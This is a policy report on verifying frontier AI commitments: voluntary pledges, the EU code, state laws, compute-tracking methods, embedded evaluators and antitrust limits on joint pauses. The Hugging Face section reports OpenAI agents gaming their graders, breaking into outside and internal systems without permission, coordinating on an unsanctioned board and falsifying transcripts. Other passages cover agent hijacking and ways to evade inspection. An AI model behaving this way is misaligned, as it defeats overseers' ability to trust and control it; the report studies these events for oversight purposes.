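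None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit or send it to the government. A critical report could therefore go only to a committee of the company's own directors. If an auditor found serious faults at one developer, the other five might never find out, and a foreign government trying to judge whether American companies were keeping their commitments might not either.

The pledges remain voluntary, but the task force can ask in January whether each company has hired somebody. The government had no part in checking the pledges in September, and this gives it a small one. Few of the companies would want to be the only one to miss a date that the White House had announced.

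### A code with a law behind it

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the code explains how to comply with the AI Act, an EU law that binds companies directly, as the Euratom treaty binds nuclear operators.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computation.

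These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code to fill in the details, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer sends the Commission a report on a model's risks before releasing the model, and normally brings in outside evaluators. The developer must submit an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and one within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

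OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, whereas Meta has to justify its own methods and can expect more questions from the Commission.

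On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also impose a fine:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and (0.03 × worldwide annual turnover)

The European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €100 billion up to €3 billion, and one with a turnover below €500 million up to €15 million. Under Euratom, it can put administrators into a company but cannot fine it. In both cases, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

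The Commission can fine a signatory that departs from the code only if it can show that the signatory broke the AI Act itself. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too little time to judge how firmly it will use them against a large American company. A developer could avoid some of the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose a large market.

Meta turned down the European code and a year later drafted the White House accord. Its objections to the code may have been sincere, and the code covers matters that the accord leaves out, such as copyright. But both texts call for internal controls and outside evaluation, so the regulator and fines behind the code were probably a large part of what Meta disliked.

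### Letting the government test a model

Some developers let government specialists test their models, often before release. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, several developers supported government testing of new models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given Britain's institute access to their models before release.

Firmer arrangements followed in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar understandings with several companies.

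In 2025 CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker could exploit them to take control of the computer the agent was using, and CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI could not force OpenAI to fix them, but a company has good reason to repair a weakness that could let criminals impersonate its customers. It would have less reason to act on a finding it could resolve only by cancelling a product.

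The US government asked for more in 2026, when the Commerce Department's standards institute announced in May a task force to evaluate leading models before release (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*). Sources at the companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the 2 June executive order and a subsequent security memorandum as a more cautious stance from an administration that had begun by scrapping its predecessor's rules.

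The June order asks companies to give the government early access to their models. An earlier version allowed up to 90 days for the review, and the final one allows 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The process is voluntary and requires no licence or approval, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The law firm Skadden nevertheless advised developers to consider allowing time for the review in their release plans, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Skadden also cited the 2023 commitments as a precedent, although Trump's order is framed as a break with Biden's approach.

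Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether companies are cooperating. The government uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the order covers, according to Defense One (2026). If a company released a model without a review, the public might not know whether the company had ignored the request or the order did not cover the model. The order gave no role to CAISI, which has the most experience with this work, and the Commerce Department would not explain why, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused more on cybersecurity and national security than on wider concerns about AI safety.

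Testers see the model the company gives them, for as long as the company allows. They learn much less about how the company trained the model or uses it internally. This is one argument for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside the company.

### California turns promises into duties

Most of the large American developers are based in California, so its legislature can regulate them without waiting for Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

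SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety policy covering catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

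Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. Developers may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

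A million dollars is very little to a company that spends billions on computing. The greater risk for the developer may be a public lawsuit in which the state obtains internal emails. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the policy, so companies could now be penalised for exaggerating their caution, which used to carry little risk.

Developers can also be sued under other laws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law, according to Duball. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court that could award damages or order changes would have more power over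 a developer than anyone has under the White House accord, but it could act only after somebody had been harmed.

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws and could still do so. The companies would then face one set of rules instead of several, or only the accord if Congress passed nothing to replace the state laws.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published policy but lets it change that policy. The developer must publish any materially changed version within 30 days and explain why it made the change. Companies have changed their policies on some important points.

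In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what those models required. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It had hoped other companies and governments would adopt rules similar to its own, but this had happened only in part. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take.

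The argument has some merit, since one company's pause does little about models built elsewhere. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise then, other developers have little reason to make promises in return that would be expensive to keep.

OpenAI had already reserved some freedom of this kind in its April 2025 safety policy. It said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, and it would announce the decision publicly. Both companies would presumably find a strict promise easier to keep if it also bound their rivals.

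On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

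Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to slow down, so the delay is some evidence that a company can act cautiously without a formal commitment. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders may be less willing to accept another delay.

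## How could a developer's compliance be checked?

When Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model, outsiders had to take its word for it. To confirm the delay, a competitor or a foreign government would need to know what Anthropic was using its chips for during that time. Anthropic knows, and the companies that rent computers to it could probably make a good guess, but neither has to tell other governments. An agreement on AI would have to give outsiders access to this kind of evidence, and how difficult that is depends on what the developer has promised.

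| Promise | What would show a breach | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model above an agreed amount of computing | Chip time that the developer's records cannot explain | The developer and its cloud provider. The chip maker knows how many chips it sold, and states can see large sites and their power lines |
| Test every model before release | A release without a test report, or a released model that differs from the one tested | The developer and the tester |
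| Protect model weights from theft | Gaps in access logs, failed break-in tests, or a copy in someone else's hands | The developer and its cloud provider, and sometimes an intelligence service |
| Stop training under stated conditions | Internal results that met the conditions, and chips that kept working | The developer has the results. Its cloud provider may see the activity |

A missed test is fairly easy to spot because a public release has a date. But a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and no outsider would see that. A broken promise to stop training is harder to prove, since a checker needs to know both that the conditions for stopping arose and that training continued. A developer may not know that its model's weights have been stolen, because the thief copies them and leaves the originals in place.

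Researchers have done the most work on the first promise, partly because computing needs equipment that people can count. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Oxford researchers, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that controls are easier to place on chips than on data or algorithms.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Suppose also that a chip capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second runs at 40 percent of that speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

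training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × full speed of each chip × share of full speed achieved)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and averages 40% of that speed (10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds). It would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips and less than three days on a million.

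Annual inspections might miss even the slowest of these runs, because one that began just after a visit would finish more than ten weeks before the next. A developer with 100,000 chips could fit a run between monthly visits, but fortnightly visits would catch it by the time it was about half finished. A developer with a million chips could finish a run within the five days' notice that international inspectors give before visiting a British solvent plant.

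If a data centre kept records that nobody could alter, inspectors could come less often, because they could check later what the chips had done. The records would expose a violation, but possibly too late to stop it. Inspectors who find a stock of nerve agent can watch a government destroy it, but a developer can copy a finished model to another building before they arrive.

A count of operations is also an incomplete check. Better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computing. If they halved the requirement every year, after three years a developer could train a model within the limit that would originally have needed eight times as much computing. A developer can also improve a model after its main training, or let it use more computing for each answer. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could share one training run and finish it in about 29 days, if the links between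 them were good enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres for this reason. They treat the size of a training run only as a rough proxy for risk.

### Counting the chips and finding them

The simplest method is for a developer to declare its data centres and let inspectors visit. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately. The method needs no new technology, but the host has to let inspectors in, and they can visit only the data centres they know about.

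A register of chips would help governments find undeclared sites. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it from owner to owner. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. But the register would start with gaps because smugglers have already moved an unknown number of chips.

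Chips could also report where they are. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the location. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. The weakness is that someone could extract the key, put it in another device close to the server and send the real chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this method. Diplomatically, the method has an advantage over a visit because it reveals only a general location.

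### Checking what the chips did

None of this shows whether a chip was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. For that, a data centre could keep a register of its work:

1. It records every job, with the chips used, the time taken, and the code and data needed to repeat it.
2. A checker picks jobs at random, runs part of each again and compares the results.
3. The data centre shows that the time left unexplained is too short for a forbidden run.

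The third step is demanding. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so a forbidden run would use only about 8 percent of that time. The developer would have to account for more than 92 percent of its chips' time before anyone could rule out a violation.

If the developer disguised the run as permitted work, about 8 percent of the recorded chip-hours would be false. A checker who sampled in proportion to chip-hours would need 37 samples for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. For a developer with a million chips, the same run would be less than 1 percent of the year's work, and the checker would need nearly 380 samples. Both figures assume that re-running a false entry always exposes it. Large jobs rarely repeat exactly, because chips may add numbers in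 a different order. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how close a re-run's result must be to the original.

Other methods would reveal less about the developer's work. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to customers, but not for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could do more, such as compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They are more doubtful about identifying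 training from power use, because a cheating state could disguise the pattern.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running a job requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre, where both sides would examine the equipment and software before using them. The developer would submit its code and data in encrypted form, and the centre would release only an agreed answer, such as whether a sample matched the developer's record. The data centres under inspection would need simple, single-purpose hardware to record what their chips were doing.

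A data centre of this kind could also help check a developer's promise to test models before release. It could confirm that the released model was the one tested, and run a foreign government's tests without revealing the weights to the government or the questions to the developer. Some Nvidia chips already have a secure mode meant for confidential work, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined intelligence service. They call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Even a perfectly secure test could mislead, because a model might deliberately perform badly or have learned to do well on the test without being safe.

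### Asking the staff

Employees may know things that a chip register would not record, such as whether a manager ignored a test result or ordered a training run to continue. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim, and governments could start both without new technology. California already protects employees of large developers who report serious dangers. An employee of a secret state project would take a much greater risk by reporting, and an employee who owns shares in a developer might prefer not to know about violations. As AI agents do more of the research, fewer people may know enough to report a violation.

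### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say "a few years". They are less confident about systems to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which they rate "maybe" after five years. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to stay limited even then, because armed forces are unlikely to let rivals study their weapons.

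Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement that governments need soon. They accept that most of the technical methods require years of research, but argue that physical access can often replace them. States frightened enough to let foreign inspectors into their data centres could begin without secure chips or a shared data centre.

The two reports disagree more about how much access governments would grant than about engineering. Scher is also one of the Oxford report's many authors. That report assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same technology and that a treaty may have to cover even their work. If so, inspectors cannot have unrestricted access, and the technical methods have to come first. This seems the safer assumption for the United States and China at present. A serious accident could change what they would accept, but it would not make untested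 hardware ready any sooner.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

All these methods are easier for someone who already works inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and asked governments to require the same of other developers. Embedding evaluators was the first step of his three-step plan, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

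Anthropic soon named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that the company had begun to give such access to a team from the non-profit evaluator METR and was also working with another evaluator, SecureBio. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation. Accenture may meet them, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

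The six members of the METR team have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the terms for publication. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed.

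Both Amodei and Anthropic have compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank supervisor is a public official with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove him. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to step aside from an audit.

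METR's record is some evidence that it can still criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR also took no payment for its next large assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Under the White House accord, by contrast, developers will hire their auditors. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. That funding makes it less dependent on the companies for money, but it still depends on them for access.

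### What the first large assessment found

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

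The public could see little of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. The redaction right it described in October was much narrower, and reports written under those terms will be a better test of them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use unreleased models itself. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive.

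Still, the confidential version of Anthropic's August risk report gave METR information directly relevant to a promise to stop. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than double, according to Brinsa. The best estimate in the confidential version was also slightly under double, but Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

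METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have worked this out. If a treaty had required Anthropic to halt at such a threshold, the parties could have disagreed in good faith about whether the models had reached it, and the outcome would have depended on data seen only by Anthropic and the outside reviewers it had given access.

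Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about verification is premature. In Cotra's view, companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An embedded evaluator can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but it is harder to establish whether those tests mean the model is safe, and the company's own researchers may not know.

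Other developers have given METR access for shorter periods. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the trial, which examined the dangers of AI agents used inside the companies. In October METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. But no other developer appears to have matched Anthropic's commitment to keep evaluators on site.

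### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher to investigate. They planned to work at its offices for two days but worked there for six, because OpenAI asked them back twice, once so it could answer questions about the data and once so it could give them a fuller set after they had complained of gaps.

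For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI provided more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including the models' written reasoning. This was far too much to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI paid METR nothing but gave it about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis.

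The material was enough to reconstruct much of the attack. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used the board, and about 700 of them joined the break-in. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If OpenAI had published all this itself, readers would have had more reason to wonder what it had left out.

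The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. Some worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. Inspectors have always had to consider whether a company has altered its records, but here the company's software altered them without the company's knowledge, which is a new problem for verification. A register of computing work would therefore need protection from the models whose training it recorded.

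OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore could not establish which part of the training had caused the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that a full investigation should answer both questions and could take weeks or months.

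OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed without a note saying so. One rule limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledged that this had affected its judgment about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less need to consider future invitations.

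### An inspectorate that needs no accuser

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers linked to the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, have proposed inspectors who would answer to states. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states nearly always had the parties inspect each other, while 47 percent of the mechanisms in treaties among more states used inspectors from an institution. Those institutions used cameras and other remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties did.

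They conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members would need a new organisation, modelled partly on the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. It would continuously look for signs of unusual computing in data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and in information that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when something looked wrong.

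No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most original part of the Uppsala proposal, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is to have certain anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. They think this matters most when the suspect has a powerful ally.

It is a good answer to that problem, but it shifts some of the political dispute to the definition of an anomaly. Governments would have to agree on one in advance, and each would look for a definition that spared its own companies. False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose the system watched 500 data centres and wrongly flagged each one on one day in a thousand. That would lead to about 180 needless inspections a year, when the OPCW plans only 241 industry inspections of all kinds. A higher threshold would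 reduce false alarms but make it easier to hide a run. Even after an alarm, inspectors would still need the state to let them in.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe where the comparison with older treaties fails. A nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the rules would need constant revision. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to hire people who could recognise a disguised training run, and would keep losing them to the companies they inspected.

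Anthropic's arrangement is nearly the reverse. METR's staff see a great deal but cannot demand more, whereas the Uppsala inspectors would have a right to visit but would start with power readings and export records. One arms control precedent, the 1987 missile treaty, combined a right of entry with a permanent presence. Thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and watched what left its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. But they were watching for missiles, which are much harder to smuggle out than a file of model weights.

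### Trade secrets and state secrets

Developers have more reason for secrecy than most chemical companies had. An idea that makes training cheaper may be worth billions, and a visitor can memorize it. Evaluators may also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

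The usual reply is that inspectors need to know much less than developers fear. They can count chips without seeing code, and limit the connections between chips without knowing what the chips compute. Managed access, which lets chemical plants cover sensitive equipment during inspections, could also work in a server hall. This reply is convincing for a limit on computing but weaker for a promise to halt, because the evidence needed to check that promise is often what the developer wants to keep secret, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

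Governments also object, because their armies and intelligence agencies use AI, sometimes on the same kinds of chips and perhaps in the same buildings as commercial customers. An inspector who learns what a data centre does also learns whether it is worth attacking. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. Their shared data centre is meant to reduce the conflict, but each side would have to be certain that the other had hidden nothing in the equipment. They also advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible.

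States could exempt their military data centres, much as Euratom exempts nuclear material in military use. The exemption would become a loophole if the sites were large, so a treaty could let each state keep only a small number of chips hidden, provided that the register accounted for all the others. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Armed forces that expect to depend on AI would probably ask for many more chips.

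## Does competition law let rival developers bind one another?

If OpenAI and Anthropic signed a contract to stop training larger models until both had passed a safety test, a customer of either company could sue them. Even if inspectors confirmed that both had stopped, the contract would still be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) exists largely to prevent such agreements, on the theory that they harm customers.

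### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A company that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1, because a violation requires an agreement with someone else. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and courts can infer one from what companies do.

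Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors outright, or "per se", whatever the defendants' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

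A joint pause looks like a limit on output, and the Supreme Court wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright. Because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules, the court still weighed the college sports association's cap on televised football games before striking it down. The court also recognised that judges may avoid condemning an agreement outright when they have little experience with its type, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out. That could help AI developers, but the argument about needing shared rules would not, since a developer can build a model without its rivals' help.

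An agreement to slow research can be unlawful too. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled and agreed to stop.

The Justice Department can prosecute a breach of Section 1 as a crime, and executives can go to prison. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and customers can also bring civil cases, and customers who win recover three times their loss. If a pause cost each of 10 million subscribers $10, the companies would owe $300 million, and the court could make any one of them pay all of it.

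### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price. It argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering, and that people would die when structures failed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

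Under the ruling, developers could still argue that shared safety tests help competition by producing more reliable models and so giving customers more to choose from. They would struggle to use the main argument for a joint pause, which is that competition itself makes AI too dangerous.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale. A company's lawyers could not be confident that a judge would find that difference sufficient.

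### Four versions of a joint pause

AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a plan for joint pauses in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, its developer would stop training and deploying it. Other developers would hear about the failed test and stop work on similar models, and none would publish related research. They would resume once they had studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

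Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the plan, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

| Version | What developers promise | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing. Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | In a contract with one another, to commission tests, report failures and pause | Considerable. A court could condemn it outright |
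| Shared auditor | In separate contracts with one auditor, to pause when the auditor reports a failure by any of them | Less than a direct contract, but still real |
| Legal requirement | Nothing. A law orders the pause | None |

Developers that each contract with the same auditor make no direct promises to one another. But one company's failed test would still stop another's work, so Felstead thinks a court might treat the separate contracts as a joint limit on output. A court would be more likely to weigh the arrangement under the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and applied fixed tests without discretion.

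Courts have inferred agreements among competitors from their separate deals with another company. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to set minimum ticket prices at certain other cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired with one another, although there was no direct evidence that they had discussed the plan. AI developers who signed identical contracts with one auditor, each knowing that the others were signing too, would be in a similar position.

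An effective pause needs a firm commitment, prompt notice of failed tests, some way to check that everyone has stopped, and a penalty for cheating. As Felstead observes, these features would prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A price-fixing cartel needs them as well, because each member gains by secretly selling more than its share. Developers could reduce the legal risk by keeping their promises vague, but then they would have little reason to believe one another.

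### The lawsuit of September 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, and asked governments to support a global effort. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

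Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day, according to the plaintiffs' account in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

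On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and want triple damages and an order to stop. They do not say that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but say the companies may not agree among themselves to slow down.

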